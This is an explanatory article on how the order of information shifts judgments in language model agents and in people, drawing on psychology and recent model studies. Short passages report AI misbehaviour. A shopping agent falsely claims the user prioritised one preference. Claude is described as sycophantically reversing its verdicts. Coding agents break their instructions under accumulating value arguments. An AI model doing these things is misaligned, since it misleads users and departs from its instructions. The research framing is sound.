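# Order and recency effects on value judgments in language model agents

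## What an order effect is and how an agent meets information in sequence

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused only by the order in which the same material arrives. Psychologists have documented order effects in people for decades, and since at least 2023 researchers have reported them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The effects matter more when a model works as an agent, taking actions through tools over several steps. An agent reads a long series of instructions, documents and notes, in an order set by a person or program, before it recommends or does anything.

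Suppose a city asks an agent whether to publish the names of landlords who fail safety inspections. The agent first reads a memo arguing that tenants have a right to know, then one arguing that publication punishes owners before they can appeal. It recommends keeping the names private. A clerk starts a fresh session with the same two memos in reverse order, and this time the agent recommends publication. If the switch recurs whenever the clerk repeats the exercise, the order of the memos produced it.

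The landlord example is invented, but *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested something similar in a legal setting. It gave models acting as judges the arguments of two opposed parties, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The models' conclusions switched in between 11.2% and 57.8% of trials, depending on the model. The models were deciding who should win a legal dispute, which is close to a moral verdict but not the same.

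### Measuring an order effect

Call the two pieces of material A and B. The basic measure is the judgment after reading A and then B, minus the judgment after reading B and then A:

D = J(AB) − J(BA)

Suppose memo A argues for publication, memo B argues against it, and the agent rates the policy from 0 (reject) to 10 (adopt). The agent gives 4 after reading A then B, and 6 after reading B then A, so D = 4 − 6 = −2. The rating is lower when the opposing memo comes last, so the later material weighs more, which is a recency effect. If the ratings were 6 and 4 instead, D would be +2 and the earlier material would weigh more, which is a primacy effect. The signs have these meanings only if A is the favourable item.

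In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with an incriminating part (A) and an exonerating part (B). The models rated from 1 to 10 how probable it was that the defendant committed the crime. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.54 when the incriminating part came first (AB) and 4.77 when it came last (BA), so D = −1.23. The newer GPT-5.2 averaged 4.79 and 5.02, so D = −0.23. Both are recency effects, though GPT-5.2's is small. The ratings are factual judgments with moral consequences.

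The average of the two orders, 5 in the landlord example, is a first estimate of the agent's stance, meaning the position a model holds on a question once effects of wording and order cancel out. Counterbalancing means presenting the same material in every relevant order, either to measure an order effect or to average it away. Swapping the order does not remove every bias, though. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, showed Google's small Gemma 4-e4b model two blocks of text that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". She ran each pair in four versions, varying which block came first and which word was labeled as the recent update. Without the second swap, a built-in preference for the word "Waterfall" could have been mistaken for deference to the newer source. Fitch reports half-effects, meaning the shift away from the midpoint, so a gap of 2 between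 the two orders would appear in her tables as 1.

When the output is a choice instead of a rating, J becomes the share of runs that pick a given answer, and averaging D across questions can hide order effects that cancel out. If reversing the memos on 100 policy questions changes 30 recommendations, 15 in favour of whichever memo came first and 15 in favour of whichever came last, D averages zero. A flip rate, the share of judgments that change, counts all 30, but it also counts random changes, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs. *RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs in one order from the disagreement between runs in different orders. If disagreement is 10% within one order and 30% across orders, the difference of 20 percentage points is attributed to order.

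Testing every order is impractical for longer sequences, which need another design, because ten items have more than three million possible orders. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list and filled the other positions with the same neutral text. In four models, the stated belief about a factual question shifted more when the evidence came first.

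### How text reaches an agent

A model's output depends only on its training and its context, which is all the text it can read when it produces that output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The agent's context usually starts with a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, followed by the conversation with the user. Each time the agent opens a file, searches the web or runs a program, the result goes at the end of the context, and the model reads the whole sequence again before its next step. The context therefore keeps growing, and Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out that the user's own request may be a small part of it.

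Contexts have a maximum length. When a session nears the limit, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarises the session so far and work continues from the summary. The agent then reads the material in the order of the summary, whatever the original order was.

Persistent memory is stored text from earlier sessions that software puts back into an agent's context. Some of it loads at the start of a session. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, loads instruction files just after the system prompt, in order from the top of the file system down to the user's working folder. The file closest to that folder therefore comes last, regardless of its age. According to the documentation, Claude may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions.

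Other notes enter in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the example of a user who asks for help with a customer service ticket. The agent lists the files in its memory folder, requests the customer service guidelines, receives their contents as a tool result, and then drafts a reply. The guidelines may be months old, but they appear after today's request, close to the point where the model starts to write. Other systems score stored notes, for instance on their similarity to the task, and use the scores to choose which to retrieve. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, that an old summary can override new evidence because it is retrieved more strongly.

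A memory's position in the context can differ from the date of the event it describes. Some memory systems already store several dates for each fact. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) records when a fact was true and when the database stored it. *Time and Space* (2026) distinguishes when an event happened, how long a fact held, and when the system learned of it, so that "was the trip still planned on 27 January?" and "did I know about the trip before I paid for it?" get separate answers. For example, a charity might ban anonymous donations in March and allow them in May. Its agent notes the May decision from an email, then finds the March minutes in June and notes the ban. A memory that lists notes in order of arrival puts the abandoned ban last, and an agent with a recency effect would lean towards it. Claude Code stamps each note with the time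 of writing, but that would not help here because the note about the ban has the later stamp.

### Four kinds of sequence

Not every reported order effect concerns the same phenomenon, as Bessis and colleagues caution. At least four sequences are easy to confuse.

Option order is the sequence in which a question lists its possible answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two situations is morally worse and showed every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. This guards against position bias, a model's tendency to favour an option or document because of where it appears. A model with a strong enough bias toward the first option answers "1" both times, and so judges each situation worse than the other.

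Evidence order is the sequence in which facts or arguments bearing on one judgment appear. The landlord memos and the Polish criminal cases are examples. The question and the answer scale stay the same, and only the order of the material the model has to combine changes. The direction of the effect varies even within this kind of order. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), models judged factual statements after reading two opposed arguments. One group of judges using Google's Gemma started out 77.0% accurate. Their accuracy rose to 94.8% when the argument for the correct statement came first and fell to 29.3% when it came second, a primacy effect far larger than the recency effect in the guilt ratings.

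Case order is the sequence in which a model judges separate dilemmas or questions. People tend to judge a bad act less harshly after a worse one. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) raises the possibility that models do too, but it presented its dilemmas one at a time and left the question open. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) had run many healthcare scenarios in one conversation, so it repeated them for all 19 model configurations with each question in a fresh prompt. The models still showed the main pattern of holding patients responsible for unhealthy behaviour but mostly choosing random allocation between them, so the earlier cases had not created it. Because the repeat removed the earlier cases rather than reordering them, it does not show what effect a different order would have had.

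The order in which events enter persistent memory can also determine which text survives. In an example from Xu and colleagues' *RoutePrism*, a memory program groups four similar records from one user and keeps only the last to arrive. When it processes the records in forward order, it keeps one about later financial activities. When it processes them in reverse, with every date unchanged, it keeps the one about the pleasure of making a budget with friends, which answers the user's later question. Across 33 such factual-recall questions, accuracy was 21% without the supporting record and 88% once the experimenters restored it. Order can also affect agents that learn from their tasks. When *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reversed the order of five learning episodes, a different learning method performed best.

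A result about one of these sequences does not establish the same result for another, because they act at different points. Option order acts when the model picks a label, evidence order while it combines arguments, and memory order before it has read anything. A model that condemns the same act under either numbering of the options may still change its judgment when two memos are reordered. Even if it would weigh both memos evenly, memory order may keep it from seeing one of them. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in agents that choose actions from a log of past results. Moving intact records around the log did not change the language models' choices, but swapping the scores attached to the actions did. The order of arrival did matter when a memory with limited space processed the log first.

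Even for option order, results from one answer format may not hold in another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, but the effect for GPT-5 mini reached 23.3 percentage points in a yes/no format.

### Value judgments and policy choices

A value judgment is a verdict about what is right, wrong, blameworthy or preferable, as distinct from a factual answer. A policy choice is a course of action that the agent recommends or carries out. Most policy choices rest on both value judgments and factual beliefs, so reordering the information can change the choice by changing either.

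*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) illustrates how to distinguish an order effect on a value judgment from confusion about the options. A community group can run the workshop it promised to four people or a different one for seven. An evaluator presents the options in both orders and each time asks the model which one the group should choose, which keeps the promise, and which serves more people. The first question requires a value judgment, and the other two have factual answers. If the recommendation changes with the order but the factual answers still identify the same workshops, the order has affected how the model weighs the promise against the number of people served. If the factual answers change too, the model has probably mixed up the options, and the result is poor evidence about its values.

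Recommending an action is also different from taking it. *Think Before You Lie* measured whether models would recommend deception, and acknowledges that this does not capture what a model would do under stress. The clearest evidence of order effects on agents' actions comes from shopping. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to buy products under two equally weighted preferences, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life. When the request named one preference first, 45 of 50 purchases were the best on that preference among the products the agent had inspected. When the order was reversed, 41 of 50 were the best on the other. The agent explained its choices by claiming that the user had prioritised whichever preference came first. Buying a laptop is not a moral decision, but the agent went wrong in ranking two considerations that the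 user had left equal, and moral decisions also require that step.

### Four views of what order does

There are four broad explanations of these findings. One is that the most recent information has the most influence. Bessis and colleagues suggest this may be because later statements in ordinary language often serve as updates or conclusions. The opposite view is that the earliest information has more influence, and *Lost in the Middle* (2025) links primacy in models' recall to an architecture that processes text in one direction. A third view is that order changes the answer but not the underlying values. This fits the finding in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) that a model's verdict can change with the instructions while the judgment readable inside the model stays almost the same. The fourth is that accumulated content matters more than its order.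 For example, the coding agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) broke their instructions more often as arguments for a competing value accumulated.

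## Order effects in human memory and moral judgment

Psychologists debated whether first or last items count more long before anyone tested a language model, and their oldest evidence comes from memory. In a free-recall experiment, people hear a list of words and then write down as many as they can, in any order. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, Bennet Murdock ran the best-known version in 1962 with 103 students from an introductory psychology course. He used lists of 10 to 40 words and calculated how often students recalled the word at each position. These rates form the serial-position curve, which is highest for the last few words, lower for the first few, and lowest in between.

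The two ends of the curve seem to have different causes. A listener can rehearse the first word alone but has to rehearse the third along with the two before it, so early words get more practice and are stored better in long-term memory. The last few words are still in short-term memory when the list ends, and people usually write those down first. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz had some participants count aloud for up to 30 seconds before recalling the list. After 30 seconds, participants no longer had an advantage in recalling the last words, but they still recalled the first words better.

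People can remember one item better than another without giving it more weight. A juror may remember the closing speech almost word for word and still find it unconvincing, while barely remembering the testimony that settled her view on the first morning. The difference D between two orders measures weight, meaning how far an item moved the judgment, rather than recall, meaning whether the item is still available in memory. Someone who reads two short memos a minute apart remembers both, so forgetting cannot explain why their order matters.

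### First impressions and delays

Asch (1946), in *Forming impressions of personality*, showed that order can affect judgment even when there is very little to remember. He read 34 people a list of six adjectives describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the list in reverse. Most of those who heard "intelligent" first described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of those who heard "envious" first described someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. This is a primacy effect on how people evaluate a person, though they were not judging right and wrong.

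Asch explained this effect by saying that the opening words set a direction and listeners interpret the later words to fit it. He denied that it was primacy in the memory researchers' sense. "Impulsive" sounded like a good quality after "intelligent" and a bad one after "envious". To test his explanation, he told 52 people that the first three adjectives described one person and the last three another, then revealed that all six described the same man. Of the 52, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 people who had heard the six adjectives as one description from the start.

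Not everyone showed the effect. When Asch gave 24 people the list in both orders, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it had not. Some of the 10 said they had waited for the end of the list before deciding. In another version, he put "evasive" after six good qualities. Some listeners gave the word little weight, but for others it overturned the whole impression, so a late item can still outweigh the earlier ones if it clashes badly enough with them.

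Later work supports a weaker form of Asch's finding. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, ran five experiments with 2,882 people in total and found a small primacy effect. She tested whether the effect occurs because listeners assume that speakers put the most important thing first. She told some participants that a person had compiled the list and others that a computer had ordered it at random, and found no evidence for this explanation. Lists of adjectives may also be a poor guide to how people judge each other in life. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) used judgments of people's actual behaviour in a series of situations, and found that overall impressions followed the later situations more closely than the early ones.

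Time between the items matters too. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer, so that all the plaintiff's material stood in one block and all the defendant's in another. They varied which block came first, how long people waited between the blocks, and how long they waited before giving a judgment. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes the experiment, which came out as follows:

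| | Judgment straight after the second block | Judgment a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No gap between the blocks | No order effect | Primacy |
| A week between the blocks | Recency | No order effect |

Memory does help explain these results. Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. When the two blocks are a week apart, the later one is still fresh just after people hear it, while the earlier one has faded, which favours the later one. After another week, both have faded and the advantage is gone. Explaining the primacy result also requires assuming that when two messages come back to back, the earlier one interferes with how people process the later one. The encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* attributes this assumption to the Yale group of persuasion researchers. The freshness of the later message hides the earlier one's advantage at first, but this effect wears off with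 time.

### The belief-adjustment model

By the early 1990s, many psychology studies had found primacy effects, many had found recency effects, and quite a few had found neither. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain all of these results. In the model, a person adjusts their belief after each item of evidence and uses the adjusted belief as the starting point for the next item.

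The belief S is a number between 0 (certainly not) and 1 (certainly). When the task is to decide whether each item counts for or against a claim, the judge takes the next item, decides which way it points, and gives it a strength s between 0 and 1. The judge then updates the belief by one of two rules:

Favourable item: new S = S + b × (1 − S) × s

Unfavourable item: new S = S − a × S × s

The sensitivities a and b, also between 0 and 1, express how strongly this judge reacts to unfavourable and favourable evidence. A favourable item moves the belief part of the way to 1, and an unfavourable item moves it part of the way to 0. The higher the current belief, the more an unfavourable item lowers it and the less a favourable item raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

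In this example, a reader of the two memos about publishing landlords' names starts at 0.5 on whether publication is right. Each memo has a strength of 0.6, and both sensitivities are 1.

If the favourable memo comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The opposing memo then lowers the belief by more than it would have from 0.5, to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.

If the opposing memo comes first, the belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The favourable memo then raises it to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

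After reading the same two memos, one reader opposes publication and another favours it. D is 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36, a recency effect. The calculation doesn't involve forgetting, so a reader with a perfect memory who follows these rules would have the same gap.

For one favourable and one unfavourable item, the gap, D, equals minus the product of the two strengths and the two sensitivities, here −(0.6 × 0.6 × 1 × 1), so it does not depend on the starting belief. Two opposing memos with strengths of 0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04, whether the reader began as a supporter or an opponent. Two items on the same side produce no gap. For example, favourable items of strength 0.6 and 0.3 take a reader from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order.

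Experiments support the central prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects when pieces of evidence conflicted, and larger ones when the pieces were further apart in value. The effects persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied an earlier version of the model to auditors, who revise their view of a company's accounts as evidence comes in.

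Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts primacy rather than recency when people read a short series of simple items and give a judgment only at the end. The first item becomes the anchor, and people make a single, usually too small, adjustment for everything that follows. This fits Asch's experiment, in which listeners heard the whole list before writing anything. If the items are complex, however, people tend to update their judgment after each one even when nobody asks them to, and the model predicts recency.

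Long series also push towards primacy, because people tire and react less to later items. In the two-memo example, suppose the reader's sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.5 by the second memo. With the favourable memo first, the belief rises to 0.8 and then falls only to 0.56. With the opposing memo first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises only to 0.44. D is now +0.12, a primacy effect. The effect changes from recency to primacy once sensitivity to the second memo drops below 0.625, which is a fairly modest loss of attention.

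Results from mock trials mostly agree with the model. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reviews studies that varied the order of evidence within one case. Most found recency effects, some found primacy effects, and one found both. The review also cites work by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that evidence was more persuasive in story order than in random order. A model that treats evidence as separate items with fixed strengths cannot capture this. The model's equations also have no term for elapsed time, so they do not explain Miller and Campbell's results.

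A recent experiment found a large advantage for the side that spoke first in a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about four detective stories and pick the culprit. In each debate, two sides accused different suspects over three alternating rounds, so the second side also had the last word. Readers were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In most of the debates, the researchers had added a rhetorical tactic to one side's arguments. Among the 72 people who read debates without one, the figures were 75% and 32%.

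These are factual judgments, and some of the 22-point gap may come from differences between the stories rather than from speaking order. Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, with the correct side first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories also differed in difficulty. In the easiest, where the correct side spoke first, 72% of readers were correct, compared with 29% in the hardest. Running each debate in both orders would separate the effect of order from the effect of the story.

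### Trolley cases

In all these experiments, people combined several pieces of material into one judgment. Moral psychologists have mostly studied case order instead, where people judge one dilemma and then another. They usually use the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the push case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the man.

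Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill reported in 1996 that the order of such dilemmas influences people's answers. Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, found the same with 336 people, mostly Berkeley undergraduates. A third of them read the switch case, a third the push case and a third both, and they rated how permissible the act was from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely). Those who read both gave diverting the trolley an average rating of 4.59 when the switch case came first and 3.80 when it came second. People who read only the switch case gave it 4.42, so most of the gap comes from the push case lowering the rating when it is read first.

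Lombrozo's participants read both cases before rating either one, so they all had the same information when they gave their ratings. Only the order in which they had read the cases varied.

Order affects judgments of the push case much less than judgments of diverting the trolley. Wiegmann, Okan and colleagues (2010) drew attention to this asymmetry in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, and Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) reproduced it with 162 people in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*. Approval of diverting the trolley was 0.60 standard deviations lower after the push case, while approval of pushing the man was about the same in either position.

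One explanation for the asymmetry is emotion. According to the psychologist Joshua Greene, the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes an aversion that lingers and affects how people judge the switch case afterwards. When the switch case comes first, it prompts people to count lives, but this does little to reduce their aversion to pushing.

Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann explain this order effect by the causal structure of the cases. In the switch case, diverting the trolley separately saves five people and kills one, and people normally focus on the rescue. The push case has a single causal chain, in which the man's death stops the trolley, so people focus on the killing. People who see the push case first are already looking for a link between the act and a death, and they find one in the switch case too. People who see the switch case first are looking for a rescue that does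 not depend on a death, and the push case has none.

To separate the two accounts, Mihailov and colleagues tested a version with teacups instead of people. A toy train is about to break five teacups, and someone can divert it towards one cup or stop a toy truck by throwing a cup at it. Few people feel horror at a broken cup, so on the emotional account the order effect should disappear, but it persisted among the 311 participants. They rated diverting the train 0.45 standard deviations less acceptable after the throwing case. They also rated throwing a cup 0.27 standard deviations more acceptable after the diverting case, which the causal account does not predict. The results count against emotion as the only cause but do not establish the causal account, and Mihailov and colleagues call the symmetrical effect a puzzle.

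The order had no detectable effect when 333 other people judged whether breaking the cup violated a household rule, instead of whether the person should break it. Judgments about what someone ought to do may therefore be easier to shift than judgments about whether an act falls under a rule, but the evidence is weak because the same paper reports order effects on some other judgments about rules.

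*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* gives reasons to doubt a simpler explanation favoured by many researchers, that people want their second answer to look consistent with their first. In five studies, 1,023 people ruled on pairs of life-and-death legal cases. In one pair, a hospital patient wanted to end his life on the premises so that his organs could save two others. He had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. Across the studies, rulings on one case in a pair stayed stable, while rulings on the other depended on whether it came first or second. Sometimes the ruling moved away from the one before it, which is the opposite of what a wish for consistency would produce.

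The remaining possibility is that an earlier case draws attention to something people would otherwise have overlooked in the later one. If so, some case-order effects might be reasonable, because noticing a relevant consideration is a good reason to change one's mind. But when the researchers tried to make the supposedly overlooked information prominent by other means, the rulings did not shift in the same way.

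### Professional philosophers

These effects may only show that most people have not thought hard about trolley problems. Some philosophers have similarly argued that experiments on laypeople reveal little about people with training in the subject, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested the defence. They gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. The dilemmas concerned the distinctions between harm as a means and harm as a side effect (the doctrine of double effect), between acting and failing to act, and between identical acts that turn out well or badly by luck. All three groups showed order effects of similar size.

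The philosophers then said whether they endorsed general principles related to the dilemmas. The order of the earlier dilemmas substantially influenced these answers too, although philosophers might be expected to reason from principles to cases.

By contrast, Lombrozo also asked her participants six general questions, such as whether lying is ever permissible if it does more good than harm, and found that it made no difference whether these came before or after the trolley cases. The two findings may be compatible. Even her question about murder, the closest of the six to the trolley cases, did not distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the principles their dilemmas illustrate. If this explains the difference, a sequence of cases can shift a person's view of a principle close to those cases without changing their broader moral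 outlook.

In a follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for factors that might make philosophers less susceptible to order and wording effects. Participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, and a comparison group with graduate degrees in other fields, judged a pair of trolley cases and two versions of a puzzle about a deadly disease, one describing the outcomes as lives saved and the other describing the same outcomes as lives lost. The philosophers were again no less susceptible than the comparison group to either effect. A forced delay, with encouragement to consider other versions of the case, did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who knew the trolley problem, reported a stable opinion on it beforehand, or claimed expertise on the issue.

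This is strong evidence that knowledge and a pause for thought are not enough to prevent order effects. However, it covers only a small set of artificial dilemmas, chosen because intuitions about them conflict. Philosophers' judgments may well be more stable on questions where their intuitions conflict less.

### What carries over to other judges

The human results suggest how order might affect any judge that reads in sequence. If the judge revises its view after each item, opposed arguments should produce recency, and the effect should grow with the strength of the arguments, while arguments on the same side should produce little or no recency. If it forms a view only at the end, or pays less attention to later items, primacy becomes more likely. With separate cases, reading a disturbing dilemma first should make a milder one look worse, but reading the milder one first should not make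 the disturbing one look much better. A judge that can explain the trolley problem well may still be influenced by the order of the cases.

A language model could match one of these patterns for different reasons than people do. Miller and Campbell's results depend on forgetting over days, but after a week's pause both memos would still be in a model's context word for word, unless the software had removed or summarised them. A model does not get tired in the way a juror does, and explaining its answers by a wish to protect its reputation for consistency is speculative at best. It may instead have learned human order effects from the human writing in its training data, or its architecture may bias it towards text in certain positions. Neither explanation requires the model to hold a running belief and adjust it item by item.

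One way to tell these apart is to change the procedure as well as the order. According to Hogarth and Einhorn, people who rate a question after every short, simple item should tend towards recency, and people who rate it once at the end should tend towards primacy. If a model shows the same recency effect under both procedures, human-like belief adjustment is probably not the cause. If the model switches from recency to primacy as people do, the cause is still uncertain, because each interim rating it writes becomes part of its context, and its later answer may be a response to that rating as well as to the memos.

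## The view that the last information counts most

On the recency view, a model that reads two conflicting passages will usually favor the later one. This tendency could come from how models attend to text or from the text they were trained on.

### Why nearby text might weigh more

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before producing a new token, the model scores the earlier ones for relevance and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. A token with a larger share has more influence on the new token. The basic calculation ignores each token's position, so designers usually add a position encoding, which makes the scores depend on position.

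Most of the common encodings favour recent text, according to Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*. One of the simplest kinds subtracts a fixed penalty m for each token of distance:

score = relevance − m × distance

A token's share of attention is proportional to e^score. Suppose m is 0.005 and each of the two memos about naming landlords is 200 tokens long. Each word of the second memo is then 200 tokens closer to the answer than the corresponding word of the first, so if the two words are equally relevant, the later one gets e^(0.005 × 200), or about 2.7, times as much attention.

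Real models repeat this calculation in many parallel units, called attention heads, and over many layers, and the penalty varies between them. With rotary encoding, probably the best-known kind, some heads give nearby tokens much more weight and others hardly do. Some recent models leave position encodings out of certain layers, but Dawes and colleagues found a recency bias in those layers too. Other layers in the same models blend each token with its neighbours, which makes nearby tokens resemble each other, and the layers without an encoding respond to that resemblance. In the small models that the researchers trained, the bias existed before training and grew stronger during it.

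Training probably strengthens the recency effect because the most recent words are usually the best guide to the next one. *Lost in the Middle* tested how training demands affect recall by training small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models trained to recall only the last one to seven nouns recalled the later ones best, while models trained to recall the whole list tended to begin with the first noun. The same architecture therefore produced different recall patterns depending on the training task. However, these results concern what a model recalls, not how much weight it gives each piece of information in a judgment.

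Models may also learn from human writing to give more weight to what comes last. Writers put updates and conclusions late and, as Bessis and colleagues point out, may save their most compelling argument for the end. *Calibrate Before Use*, by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, reported an early example of recency effects in 2021. They gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new review to label. GPT-3 tended to repeat the labels near the end of the prompt. The task involved no arguments to weigh, and copying a recent label is much simpler than being persuaded by a recent memo.

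Models that reason at length before answering may have an additional reason to favour later material. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that such models preferred the last option when asked to choose between answers. The researchers suggest that the models learned from examples in which long reasoning leads up to the right answer. To test this, they inserted a phrase like "let me think about it" between the options, and the models shifted towards later options. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, also tended to prefer the last option. The preference was weaker on factual questions than on questions about which answer people would like better, so recency may have a stronger effect where there is no agreed right answer. These findings concern the order of options rather than the order of evidence.

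*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that attention fades with distance within a single layer, but that stacking many layers shifts influence back towards the start of the text. The architecture alone therefore does not settle which effect is stronger in a particular model, and experiments are needed to find out.

### Guilt ratings in six criminal cases

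The most detailed evidence for recency in a model's judgments comes from Bessis and colleagues, who repeated an experiment that Bartosz Wojciechowski and others had run in Poland on judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background. Both experiments used the six criminal cases described earlier, each of which opened with the charges, before the incriminating and exonerating parts.

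The researchers varied the rating procedure as well as the order. In half the conditions, the model read the whole case and then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In the other half, it also gave an intermediate rating after the first part. Each trial was a fresh session with a randomly chosen case, order and procedure, and there were 720 trials for each model under each of four sets of instructions. The final ratings under the basic instructions, which closely followed those for the human participants, were:

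| Judge and procedure | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with intermediate rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with intermediate rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with intermediate rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

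Ratings were higher in every row when the incriminating part came last. GPT-4o showed a larger recency effect than people did when it gave one rating, and about the same effect when it gave two. An effect of that size can matter in practice, since reversing the order of the evidence moved GPT-4o's average from the innocent half of the scale to the guilty half when it gave an intermediate rating. Random variation is unlikely to explain the results, because the average ratings barely changed when the researchers repeated the basic version with a setting that makes the models' answers less variable.

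### What an intermediate verdict does

Asking for an intermediate rating increased the order effect in people and in both models, but in different ways. Among people, it gave the last part of the evidence more influence. Final ratings fell by 0.54 when the exonerating part came last and rose by 0.39 when the incriminating part did. In GPT-4o, it raised final ratings in both orders, by 0.70 when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part did. GPT-4o therefore became more inclined to find guilt in both orders, and the order effect grew because the increase was larger when the incriminating part came last. GPT-5.2 was between the two, with almost no change when the exonerating part came last and a rise of 0.33 when the incriminating part did.

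The belief-adjustment model predicts more recency when people update step by step, which is one reason an intermediate verdict might increase recency. Bessis and colleagues suggest another for language models, which may anchor on their own first rating. Anchoring can explain GPT-4o's behaviour in only one of the two orders. After reading the incriminating part alone, the model would presumably give a high rating, and staying near it would raise the final rating, as happened. After the exonerating part alone, the first rating would presumably be low, and staying near it should have kept the final rating down, but the final rating rose by 1.27. The researchers propose asking an unrelated question halfway through to test whether the effect comes from judging guilt early or just from answering twice.

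Models from different companies may also react differently to seeing their earlier verdicts. In another part of the legal experiment in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, models decided a case from the facts alone and then read one argument for the opposite result. The argument either came in a fresh prompt or followed the model's own first decision. One configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% of trials with a fresh prompt and in 55% when it could see its earlier decision. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, at its medium reasoning setting, switched in 17% and 11% respectively.

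The researchers attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A sycophantic model may take an argument against its stated decision as a sign that the user wants a different decision. The experiment suggests that some models, when used as agents, could become more responsive to the next document they read after announcing a provisional recommendation. It does not measure an order effect, since there was only one argument.

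### Instructions meant to reduce the bias

Bessis and colleagues also tried three other sets of instructions, based on OpenAI's advice for writing prompts. The first told the model to act as an impartial legal expert. The second told it to take its time and reason carefully. The third added that it should be ready to justify its rating with details from the case.

Only the second set of instructions reliably reduced GPT-4o's order effect, by 0.32 points from an average of about 1.5 across the two rating procedures. In GPT-5.2, the first two sets made no reliable difference, and the third increased the effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. Both models still showed a statistically significant recency effect under every set of instructions.

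The instructions also did not remove the influence of the intermediate rating. GPT-4o still gave higher final ratings after an intermediate one under every version of the instructions. In GPT-5.2, the legal-expert and justification versions increased this influence.

This is good evidence that telling a model to be careful or impartial is not a dependable fix. It is weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because the model had to reply with only a number. The experiment was about intermediate steps, so the researchers avoided asking for written reasoning, which would have added another.

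### How far the guilt ratings can be stretched

The guilt ratings are estimates of whether the defendant committed the act, but the scale runs from innocent to guilty, so a higher rating could mean that the model found the act more likely or that it was more willing to condemn the defendant. To test whether order affects the moral judgment, an experimenter could present the defendant's act as established fact, reorder the aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and ask how blameworthy the defendant is.

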